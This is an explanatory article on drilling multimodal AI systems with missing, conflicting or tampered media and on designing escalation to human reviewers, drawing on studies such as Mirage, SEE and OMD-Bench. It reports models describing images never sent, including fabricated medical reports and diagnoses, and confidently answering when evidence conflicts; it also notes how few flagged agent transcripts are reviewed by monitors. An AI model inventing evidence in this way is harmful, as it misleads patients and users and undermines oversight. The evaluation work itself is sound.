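# Testing AI systems on missing, conflicting and misleading media, and handing over safely to people

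## What a drill on damaged media tests and what a fallback must do

Multimodal AI systems use several kinds of input, such as photographs, video, sound and text, to answer questions or make decisions about, for instance, what a picture shows, whether a recording is genuine, or whether the road ahead is clear. Each kind of input is called a channel here and a "modality" in the technical literature. Channels fail in everyday use, for example when a lens gets dirty, a file arrives without its attachment, a caption belongs to another picture, or somebody edits a recording to get a particular result. If the system answers anyway, it may be wrong, and the answer will look no different from its other answers.

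Engineers respond with fallbacks and drills. A fallback is what happens in place of the system's own decision when nobody can rely on it. In a drill, engineers plant a known fault in the input and observe the whole response, including what people do. Most fallbacks begin with abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models, defines as "the refusal to answer a query". For damaged media, the term has a narrower meaning. The system declines because the evidence does not settle the question, not for other reasons such as the request being dangerous. Escalation then passes the case to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. The survey treats abstention as a step towards getting more information, and escalation is one way to get it.

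### Missing, conflicting and adversarial input

Missing input is a channel that is absent, blank or too degraded to use, such as the picture from a doorbell camera with snow on its lens. Conflicting input consists of channels that support different answers, as when a courier's photograph shows a parcel on the doorstep but the delivery note records that a neighbour signed for it. Adversarial input is media that someone made or altered to cause a wrong output, such as a photographed receipt on which an employee changed 18 euros to 78 before uploading it to the expenses program.

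Missing media is the easiest to test for, because ordinary software can often detect it without understanding the content. A few lines of code can check whether a file exists, a frame is almost uniformly black or a soundtrack is silent. Partial loss is harder. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) assembled 2,079 questions about images and documents and made roughly half of them unanswerable by altering the evidence or the question. They broke down the results by type of damage for one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), under a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers. The model abstained on 86.4% of questions where they had hidden or masked the relevant part of a document, but on only 26.2% of a separate set of illustrated exam questions where they had masked or cropped part of the picture. The two sets differ in their general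 level, so these figures are not directly comparable, but partial masking was also the hardest type of damage within the exam set. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when the structure of the input makes the gap plain, as with an absent page, but try to work with whatever is left when only part is missing.

With conflicting input, each channel can pass its own check. The courier's photograph is sharp and the delivery note is legible, so the system can find the fault only by working out what each one supports and comparing the results. On the same documents, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 37.6% of the questions where the researchers had added contradictory captions or swapped units and currencies, less than half the rate for removed evidence (there were only 85 such questions, so the figure is uncertain by about five points either way). A system can therefore do well on missing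 evidence and badly on conflicting evidence, so each needs its own test. A test of conflict has to change one channel and hold the rest constant, as the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) does.

People who tamper with media may well adapt to a defence, unlike natural damage such as snow on a lens. Someone who submits doctored receipts, for example, may change their method once the expenses program starts rejecting them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as inputs that closely resemble the original but change a model's prediction to one the attacker chose. A wholly forged recording, which has no original, is also adversarial input. NIST warns that many defences rest on experience rather than proof and may be vulnerable to "new discoveries and evolutions in attacker techniques". A fixed set of altered pictures therefore measures resistance only to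 the attacks its makers knew of. In a stricter test, the testers know how the defence works and can attack it again after every repair.

### How a drill differs from a benchmark

An ordinary benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. Madhusudhan and colleagues point out that most multimodal benchmarks assume every question has an answer, which rewards a model for always giving one. The word "drill" comes from emergency planning. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) trains responders with exercises of several sizes. Its *Exercise Descriptions* describes a drill as a supervised activity that validates one specific function and can show whether people can carry out a plan as designed. FEMA's *Drill* adds that drills have a realistic environment and give instant feedback against established standards. A fire drill, for example, tests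 the alarm, the wardens and the staircase together.

The first distinguishing feature of a drill on damaged media is that the tester plants the fault, and so knows what it is, where it sits and what the right response would be. Software engineers test their own alarms the same way. The operator of the project described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) explained, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and the project recreated specific failures on purpose to confirm that the checks meant to catch them did so.

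The correct response in a drill may also be to abstain, and how often a system does so can depend on how the tester asks. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked eleven models 300 questions about unedited photographs. For half of the questions, the photograph did not contain the answer. When the models received only the picture and the question, the eight open-source models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the three closed models on 16.3%. When He and Chen asked outright whether the picture could answer the question, the rates rose to 78.0% and 94.9%. A test that offers "cannot tell" as an option therefore overstates how well a system will abstain in service if it won't be given that option there.

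Every damaged item also needs an undamaged control version. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. It used 100 planted errors, ten per paper, some made by deleting a sentence whose absence a careful reader would notice. The paper acknowledges that this design does not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything would score very well. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends keeping a verified reference and introducing a single known change, so that any difference in the responses has only one candidate explanation.

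The control has to match the damaged item in everything except the fault. In TUBench, an older benchmark, questions about tables were made unanswerable by blanking out cells. The researchers He and Chen found that a small classifier that saw only the image could pick out those items with over 99% accuracy. A model could pass such a test by abstaining whenever a cell is blank. A better control would blank out a cell that isn't needed to answer the question.

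Lastly, a drill follows the item through every stage. The system detects the fault, withholds its answer and hands the case over. A person then decides, and that decision stops or releases the next action. A benchmark usually covers the first two stages at most. Checking a convenient intermediate point can mislead, as the software project found with its backups. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.

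### Counting the errors in an invented example

In an example with invented numbers, testers give a system 1,000 items, 100 of which they have damaged so badly that the evidence no longer settles the question. The system answers some items itself and escalates the others.

| Items | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 817 | 43 | 40 | 900 |
| Damaged | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
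| All | 837 | 63 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 63 of 900, or 7.0%. Both terms come from research on selective prediction, in which models may decline to predict. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of how to identify molecules, gives the same definitions in general form.

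A missed escalation is a case that should have gone to a person and did not. There are 40 of them among the 100 damaged items, a rate of 40%. The system happened to get half of these right, but it had no adequate evidence for those answers either. A needless escalation is a case sent to a person that the system could have decided correctly. The example has 40 among 900 sound items, or 4.4%. (This treats every sound item as one that the system could have decided. At its usual 5% error rate on sound items it would have got about two of the 40 wrong.)

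Published rates do not always use these denominators. Wen and colleagues list a measure called abstention recall, which includes sound items that the system answered wrongly among those on which it should have withheld an answer. For the same table, abstention recall is 60 of 143, or 42%, so the corresponding failure rate is 58% rather than 40%. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which denominator each one uses.

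Coverage and selective risk depend on each other. The system usually computes a confidence score and answers only if the score clears a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that a more selective system can reach a lower risk but answers fewer queries. A system that answered only its ten easiest items might make no errors. This is why *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calls selective accuracy meaningless unless coverage is reported with it, and recommends setting the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another.

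A threshold also depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Damaged media can upset calibration. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 reported uniformly high confidence on the illustrated exam questions whether or not they had an answer, and a threshold on such a score does little to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

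So far the count leaves out the people. Suppose that the reviewers err on 20 of the 100 escalated items. The whole chain then makes 63 + 20 = 83 errors. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for a given job, put this as a formula:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here R is the reliability of the whole chain, c is coverage, a is the share of the system's own answers that are correct, and h is the share of escalated cases reviewers get right. With the invented numbers, R = 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.917, which again leaves 83 errors in a thousand. Chatrath and colleagues caution that the escalated cases, on which h is measured, are not chosen at random and may be harder than average.

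### The four parts of a fallback

If the system had answered all 1,000 items at the same error rates (5% on sound items, 50% on damaged ones), it would have made 95 errors. The fallback sends a tenth of the work to people and removes only 12 of those errors. A fallback's effect depends on its trigger, reviewer, capacity and power to stop later stages.

The trigger is the condition that sends a case to the fallback. Even flawless reviewers would only reduce the total from 83 errors to 63, because those 63 never reach them. One remedy is to make the trigger a separate step that checks whether the evidence suffices before the system attempts an answer. He and Chen's results suggest that this works, but asking this outright also led the closed models to wrongly declare about 32% of the answerable questions unanswerable, up from 2%. Madhusudhan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they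 added a second model to check the first model's answers. Abstention on the unanswerable document questions rose from 74.7% to 95.2% for Sonnet 4.5, while correct answers to the answerable ones fell from 64.1% to 46.2%.

The reviewer needs both the competence and the evidence to decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI errors by looking at outputs alone. With damaged media, the reviewer should therefore see the original picture or hear the original recording, not only the system's account of it. Even then, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, can lead reviewers astray. They can also feel confident while missing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt sure of their work but missed silent defects, because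 they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Chatrath and colleagues propose working out in advance how good the reviewers must be. If the invented chain may make no more than 80 errors, its reviewers can err on 17 escalated items but not on 20.

Capacity is the number of cases that reviewers can decide properly in the time they have. Two systems of similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues tested agents on 750 audits of patient records, where GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right unaided and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, on stated assumptions about the reviewers, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. In other settings, the queue far exceeds what people can read. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and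 colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and staff review about 50.

The safe default, the action taken while no valid decision exists, determines what happens to cases that nobody reviews in time. It might be withholding a payment or stopping a car. Suppose the reviewers in the example have time for only half of the 100 escalated items, with the same proportion of sound and damaged items as in the full 100, and the system's own answers stand for the rest. Sixteen of those 50 unreviewed answers will be wrong, raising the chain's total of wrong answers to 89. With a safe default, the 50 items are delayed but produce no wrong answers. Whether that is better depends on the consequences of a delay.

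Finally, the fallback must be able to stop later stages. An error propagates when later stages act on it, and a correction that arrives afterwards may not undo what they did. Suppose the system asks for review but forwards its provisional answer at the same time. The later stages then act on all 1,000 machine answers, 95 of them wrong, as if there were no fallback, even though the records show 60 damaged items correctly escalated and 80 escalated cases correctly decided. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* lists two related concerns from its own incidents: whether a check's authority was limited enough that a wrong result could not immediately trigger harmful action, and whether missing or empty results stayed visible. A later stage that reads an empty result as "no problem found" turns a missing input into a decision that nobody made.

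## Images removed without telling the model

The simplest test for missing input is to ask a model about a picture without sending it. This also happens by accident when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment before calling the model. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study published in March, ran this test on leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More often than not, the models described a picture that nobody had sent. The researchers call this the mirage effect and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to material it has. In a mirage, the model invents the whole input, although its answer may still be correct.

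### The Phantom-0 questions

Their test set, Phantom-0, contains 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from radiology to birds and number plates. Every question presupposes a picture, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Asadi and colleagues usually sent only the question, with no hint that a picture was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image. GPT-5 then sorted the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing picture nor showed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

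Averaged over the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Each of these answers was a missed escalation, since no question came with its picture. The researchers then added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data, and most models produced mirages for 90–100% of the questions. The instruction was meant to keep answers close to the evidence but had the opposite effect, perhaps because it implies that there is some evidence. The exact rates depend on how GPT-5, one of the tested models, classified the answers. With ten questions per category, one answer changes a category's rate by ten percentage points.

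The models invented specific details. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with textbook detail. GPT-5 also wrote a chest X-ray report that found no acute abnormality, and it followed the standard format so a doctor could not tell from reading it that there was no X-ray.

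The researchers sent Gemini 3 Pro five prompts, 200 times each, about a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases together clearly outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Every prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the test shows how the model responds when software wrongly reports an attachment, not how often it would diagnose disease from a bare question. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could still get a false alarm from one model and false reassurance from another.

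### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six public benchmarks, with and without the images. From the two results they calculate a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 71%.

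On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images (their mirage score), and averages for individual benchmarks ranged from about 60% to 99%. Some of this score is luck. MicroVQA offers five options, so blind guessing would get about 20% right. Subtracting those 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy with and without images lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%. Luck matters more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where a model that got 80% right with images could reach a mirage score of 62.5% by guessing. The rest of the score comes from clues in the wording, general knowledge, and questions that may have been in the training data, so it does not show what share of the pictures the models ignored.

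The paper also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, which means a mirage score above 50%. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro do not fit this. That model answered 32.1% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, a mirage score of 47%. It scored 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71% on MicroVQA, so the average does not show how much models differ.

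The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had practised on the benchmark's style of question and the radiologists had not, so the comparison is weak evidence of their skill. But it shows that a high score on this benchmark is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

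Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean. They run every model without images, discard each question that at least one model gets right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with images restored. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA and about three quarters of two other benchmarks. The models' ranking then changed on two of the three benchmarks. However, the method discards questions answered by lucky guesses along with those whose answers leaked. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard. GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance and suggests that the wording of many remaining questions points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean supports only relative comparisons among the models used for the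 cleaning.

### Telling the model that the picture is missing

In what the researchers call guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when the prompt didn't mention the removal. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse in guess mode in 23 subjects and better in five.

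Warning the model that the image is missing makes a difference, even though the model has the same evidence either way. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the warning makes the model more cautious, so that it reasons only from what the question says. Without the warning, they suggest, the model proceeds as if there were an image and picks up subtler patterns in how the questions were written. They inferred this from the outputs of a single model and did not check it against the model's internal workings, so it remains a hypothesis.

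He and Chen examined the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. In the later layers, they separated answerable from unanswerable questions about as well when the model simply answered (90%, where chance is 50%) as when the researchers asked it to judge answerability (92%). Yet open models of this kind seldom abstained unless asked. He and Chen suspect that training rewards producing an answer so heavily that the internal signal has little influence on the response. A direct statement or question about the evidence may increase that signal's influence.

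A guess-mode check will therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image. A few words about attachments can also make a model more or less likely to acknowledge that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' own chat applications acknowledged a missing image more often than the same models did when a program called them directly. The difference disappeared when they added a line saying there was one attachment. A program should therefore count the files in the outgoing request rather than take the number from a fixed template. The prompt should include phrases such as "based on the image" only when there is an image.

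### Missing images in newer models

All the models in the Stanford study have since been superseded. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE), a benchmark published by Han, Zhang and colleagues in August 2026, tested newer ones. Its revised version covers 28 models, including Qwen models from Alibaba, the Chinese company where the researchers mainly work. Its 1,116 questions come from laboratory work in chemistry, biology and materials science and rely on images such as spectra and microscope pictures. The researchers ran every question again without its images, producing 31,248 text-only runs. In 2,888 of them (9.2%), the model said that visual evidence was missing and withheld an answer.

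Almost none of the models were close to that average. Three accounted for 57% of all the acknowledgements, and the other 25 together acknowledged the missing image in 4.4% of their runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never did.

| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Withheld an answer, citing the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
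| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answer the questions almost equally well with the images, but Astra was about 60 times as likely as Argon to withhold an answer when the images were missing. A model that reads images well evidently does not necessarily abstain without them. SEE scores every abstention as an error, so Argon has higher accuracy than Astra without images. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order for a drill on missing images.

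Han and colleagues note that the 9.2% needs careful interpretation. Their prompt asked for an answer, offered no way to decline, and told the model to read the question and images carefully, which again implies that images are there. The text also still held usable clues, even though the benchmark's makers had tried to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone. Across the 28 models, accuracy was 21% without images and 35.5% with them. A model could use these clues without inventing a picture, so the other 90.8% of runs are not all mirages. SEE also counts a guess that mentions the missing image as an ordinary answer, whereas the Phantom-0 rules would have credited the model for mentioning it, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. For ten models, the questions differed slightly between the two conditions, for example in how the options were laid out. These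 differences affect the accuracy comparison more than the count of acknowledgements.

### Black frames and silent soundtracks

An older test, *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, November 2025), applies the method to video and sound. The researchers started with 658 short clips in which a visible object makes the sound, such as a ringing church bell. They turned all the frames black or replaced the soundtrack with silence, then asked the models to choose a label for what the clip showed or for what could be heard. (They also swapped soundtracks between clips, which makes sound and picture conflict instead of removing either.) The four models in this part of the work, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, were already dated.

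Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the sound correctly in 46.6% of intact clips and 54.4% of clips with the soundtrack silenced. It must have inferred the silenced sounds from the picture. When the frames were replaced with black, it still named the object they had shown in 45.3% of clips, presumably from the sound. A score based on correct labels would count these answers as successes, even though the evidence the question asked about had been removed. A label inferred from a picture of a bell is useless to someone who needs to know whether an alarm actually rang.

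Chen and colleagues then trained the model to answer from the channel the question named. Its success at naming sounds in silent clips fell to 16.2%, and at naming objects in black frames to 8.5%. On questions the remaining channel could answer, its accuracy rose to 82.5% for sound and 95.3% for pictures. The researchers read the lower scores as a sign of more reliable behaviour. The model did stop borrowing answers from the other channel, but the scores do not show that it abstained, because a wrong label and a refusal both count as incorrect.

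### Checking the file before calling the model

The simplest remedy is for ordinary software to check that the file arrived, that it opens, and that the number of images matches what the question refers to. The check should run on the request just before it goes to the model, because a file can upload successfully and then be lost in a later step. If the check fails, the program can ask the user to send the picture again without calling the model, so the model cannot produce a mirage about a picture that never arrived. None of these studies measured how many errors such a check would prevent in practice.

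The program would accept black frames and silent soundtracks unless it also tested brightness and volume. Even those tests would miss a picture of the wrong patient, or dirt on a car's camera that hides an important part of the road.

Some systems have to work without an image, for instance when customers can choose whether to attach a photograph to a complaint. An explicit marker that no image is attached is useful in these cases. The guess-mode experiment shows that a marker changes what a model does, but it doesn't show that the result is safer, because the sentence containing the marker also told the model to guess. It would be better to tell the model that the image is missing and that it should leave open any question that depends on it. Designers would still have to test that wording on ordinary complaints, because He and Chen saw needless abstentions when they asked models outright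 whether questions were answerable.

### Comparing answers and reading activations

It is harder to tell when a model receives an image but doesn't use it. Asadi and colleagues propose comparing the model's answers with and without the image. If removing it barely changes the answers to a certain type of question, the model is probably not using the image. They report that MARCUS, a companion system for diagnosing heart disease, compares its component models' answers in this way and also uses rephrased questions. They say this reduced its mirage rate to zero without loss of diagnostic accuracy, but the result comes from the same research group and covers one medical field.

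Sending a reviewer every answer that stays the same without the images would raise many false alarms, because a model can read a picture properly and reach the answer it would have guessed anyway. The published counts for MicroVQA imply that GPT-5.1 gave the same correct answer with and without images on at least 258 questions, 40% of those it got right with images. All 258 would go to the reviewer. (Of the 802 questions that B-Clean discarded, GPT-5.1 got about 604 right with images and only 346 wrong without them.) Each question also needs at least two runs, which adds cost and delay. The method therefore suits periodic audits, or small numbers of high-stakes decisions, better than routine traffic.

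Another approach is to read the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained such probes on two open models. To label each answer, they asked the model the same question without the image. They labelled the answer mirage-like if the model repeated it in similar words, and sound if the model said it could not tell. To stop the probes from learning only which topics produce mirages, they paired rephrasings of the same question that led to different labels.

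On questions from VQA-RAD, a simple probe given only the activations from the run with the image was right 72% of the time for Qwen3-VL-32B and 75% for the much smaller Ovis2.5-2B, where chance is 50%. On the two other benchmarks, its accuracy was only about 57% for Qwen. A probe given the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD and 71–91% elsewhere. However, this second probe needs both runs, and the labels came from comparing the two runs' answers. It may therefore detect much the same thing as a direct comparison of the outputs, without saving any computation.

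Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages arise in two ways. Sometimes a model forms something like a false image internally, and sometimes it ignores the picture and answers from the text. If so, cleaning up the wording of questions would help only in the second case. They present this as a hypothesis because their labels rest on rules of thumb and their evidence is correlational. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models usually lack.

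### The cost of training a model to abstain

Developers can instead train a model to abstain. He and Chen taught two small models to state whether they would answer or abstain before writing anything else. On their test questions, the share of correct decisions about whether to answer rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the smaller model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the larger. These figures don't measure whether the answers themselves were right.

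Any such training can also make a model withhold answers that it used to get right. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted each of these losses. He took a small model that had already learned its task and added abstention in several ways. His method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged and uses a probe to score whether each question is answerable. If the score falls below a threshold, the program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above", which was an option on every question. He used a separate set of questions to choose a threshold that kept the losses on that set within a fixed limit.

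| Method | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Correct answers lost, out of 5,626 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 87.5% | 140 |
| The same probe at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |

Ordinary refusal training also corrected 33 earlier errors, which ReFrain cannot do because it only blocks answers. On a smaller set of new images, ordinary training lost four correct answers and corrected five errors. It also abstained correctly slightly more often than ReFrain with the 0.5% budget, which lost no correct answers. The large gap in the table may therefore not hold everywhere. Zhang's unanswerable questions also had a picture. They were unanswerable because the options lacked the right answer or made no sense, or because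 the picture did not fit the question, so the results do not show how well the method works when the image is missing.

The acceptable loss of correct answers depends on how often unanswerable questions turn up. They made up nearly half of Zhang's test, but in a working system they might be one in a hundred. If the rates in the table held for 10,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, moving from the 0.5% budget to the probe's default threshold would catch 18 more of the unanswerable questions and lose about 510 correct answers. That trade may be worthwhile where a missed case means an untreated heart attack and a lost answer means a few minutes of a doctor's time, but it would make little sense for a shopping assistant.

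## Video, sound and text made to disagree

A video may show a dog while the accompanying text describes a piano, though neither looks faulty on its own. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (OMD-Bench), which Al Nazi, Dipta and Parvez published in March 2026, tests how AI models handle such conflicts. The researchers swapped material between test items at random, so the conflicts are cruder than those an attacker would design.

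### One item in eight versions

People can recognise each of the benchmark's 27 subjects, such as a dog, a train or a piano, from the video, the sound or a written passage alone. Annotators given only one channel named the subject correctly in 93–95% of cases, whichever channel it was. If the channels were not similarly clear, a model that followed the text might simply be following the clearest evidence.

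The researchers wrote 255 questions about these subjects. To answer one, a model has to recognise the subject and know a fact about it. The five options are the correct answer, three answers that would be correct for other subjects, and an option to abstain. Each question comes in eight versions, one for every combination of intact and replaced channels (2 × 2 × 2), which makes 2,040 items. A replaced channel carries material about another subject, drawn at random. The researchers built each item twice, once with real recordings and once with AI-generated video and sound, for 4,080 in all. Accuracy on the two sets differed by less than two percentage points on average, so the figures below come from the AI-generated set unless stated otherwise.

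For example, an item about a dog could have the invented question "What are its young called?" and the options puppy, kitten, foal, cub and "cannot tell". When the researchers replace a channel in this example, the replacement video shows a train, the replacement sound is rain and the replacement text describes a piano. The table gives the eight versions, the share of items on which annotators judged abstention correct, and the average accuracy of ten models that answered without reasoning step by step. The percentages cover all 255 questions.

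| Video | Sound | Text | Abstention correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | Dog | 0% | 90.0% |
| Train | Dog | Dog | 0% | 83.9% |
| Dog | Rain | Dog | 0% | 89.3% |
| Dog | Dog | Piano | 0% | 70.5% |
| Train | Rain | Dog | 0.4% | 79.6% |
| Train | Dog | Piano | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| Dog | Rain | Piano | 0.4% | 68.7% |
| Train | Rain | Piano | 97.6% | 52.6% |

Average accuracy falls from 90.0% with no channel replaced to 81.2% with one, 61.6% with two and 52.6% with all three. The last figure measures a different skill from the first, because abstaining is nearly always the correct response when every channel is replaced. The models therefore answered roughly half of these items when they should have abstained. Their scores in this condition ranged from 16.1% for VideoLLaMA2, an open model, to 81.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0. In one item that was originally about a cat, the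 small open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 received a passage about *Black Beauty*, a novel about a horse. It answered that the subject was a cat, on the grounds that being born on a farm fits the life of a cat.

### The weight of the text

When the researchers replaced only one channel, the other two still agreed, so the models should have followed those two. Replacing the text lowered the models' accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video and less than one for the sound. In one item, Gemini 2.5 received the video and sound of a car with a text about bells. The question was about car engineering and the answer was Germany, but the model ignored the video and sound and chose Italy, basing its answer on medieval bell foundries.

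Even a very short text can mislead a model. Chen and colleagues put a brief false caption, such as "Vehicle", before questions about clips whose picture and sound matched. Accuracy fell substantially for all four models they tested. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the false caption reduced accuracy more than a soundtrack from another clip did.

The passages in OMD-Bench may also be richer than the clips, since, as the researchers acknowledge, a narrative passage can carry clues beyond the name of its subject. The similar recognition rates don't rule this out, because people scored so close to the maximum on every channel that a difference in richness would hardly show.

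The paper's claim about sound is weaker. The paper calculates a Shapley value for each channel, which is the average change in accuracy from restoring that channel, taken over all combinations of the other two. For sound, this value is negative in seven of the ten models, and the paper concludes that sound actively harms most of them. However, the calculation compares items the model should answer with items where it should abstain. Gemini 2.0 scored 10.2% with only the sound intact, where it had to answer, and 81.8% with nothing intact, where it had to abstain. That comparison accounts for almost all of its Shapley value of −24 points. A model that abstained in both cases would show the same pattern even if the sound had no effect on it. The safer conclusion is that the models made little use of sound, since replacing it alone changed so little.

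### Confidence and step-by-step reasoning

Confidence here is the probability a model gave to the option it chose. For Gemini 2.5, average confidence fell only from 99.7% with all channels intact to 96.9% with all three replaced, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60.0%. High confidence is justified when a model correctly abstains, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 3 percentage points to 37.

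A confidence threshold would therefore stop few of the bad answers. The model's confidence averaged 96.9% on the fully replaced items, where no channel showed the right subject, so a threshold of 90% would let through at least 69% of its answers to them. Confidence fell more in some open models. Uni-MoE-2's average dropped from 91.8% to 68.1%, though its accuracy fell further, to 43.5%.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 90.0% to 91.8% on intact items and from 61.6% to 65.7% with two channels replaced, but lowered it from 52.6% to 45.8% with all three replaced. Gemini 2.0 changed most, gaining almost six points on intact items and losing almost 29 where it should have abstained. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning makes a model more committed to giving an answer. Step-by-step reasoning also made the confidence scores less useful, because six of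 the eight models with available scores now had an average confidence of at least 98% in every condition.

### The abstention calibration error

To summarise how well a model abstains, the researchers compare its abstention rate with the rate that the annotators judged correct. They do this separately for items with zero, one, two and three replaced channels, and average the four gaps:

ACE = (|a₀ − h₀| + |a₁ − h₁| + |a₂ − h₂| + |a₃ − h₃|) ÷ 4

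ACE stands for abstention calibration error, a is the model's abstention rate, h is the annotators' rate, and the small number is the count of replaced channels. For Gemini 2.5, the rounded figures are:

| Channels replaced | Gemini 2.5 abstained | Abstention correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 20.0% | 1.2% | 18.8 |
| 3 | 59.6% | 97.6% | 38.0 |

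The best of the ten models had an average gap of about 15.9 points. A perfect score is zero, but a model that never abstained would score 24.7, because abstention is almost never correct in three of the four groups. The two worst models, Phi-4 and VITA-1.5, scored 23.8, barely better than never abstaining.

The measure also combines missed and needless abstentions, which have different consequences. With step-by-step reasoning, the ACE of Gemini 2.0 improved slightly, from 21.1 to 19.5, because the model made fewer needless abstentions. But its abstention rate on fully replaced items, where no answer was justified, fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. An operator who looked only at the ACE would see an improvement, although missed escalations on those items had more than doubled. And since the ACE compares overall rates, a model could abstain on the right number of items but the wrong ones and still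 get a perfect score. A drill should report missed and needless escalations separately, item by item.

### Labels for items with two replaced channels

The ACE also depends on the annotators' labels, and the labels for items with two replaced channels are questionable. The researchers drew each replacement independently from the 26 other subjects, so the two replacements show the same subject in only about 4% of these items. In the other 96%, the three channels show three different subjects, as in the version with a train, rain and a text about a dog. Yet the annotators marked abstention as correct for only 0.4–3.9% of items, depending on the set and which two channels were replaced.

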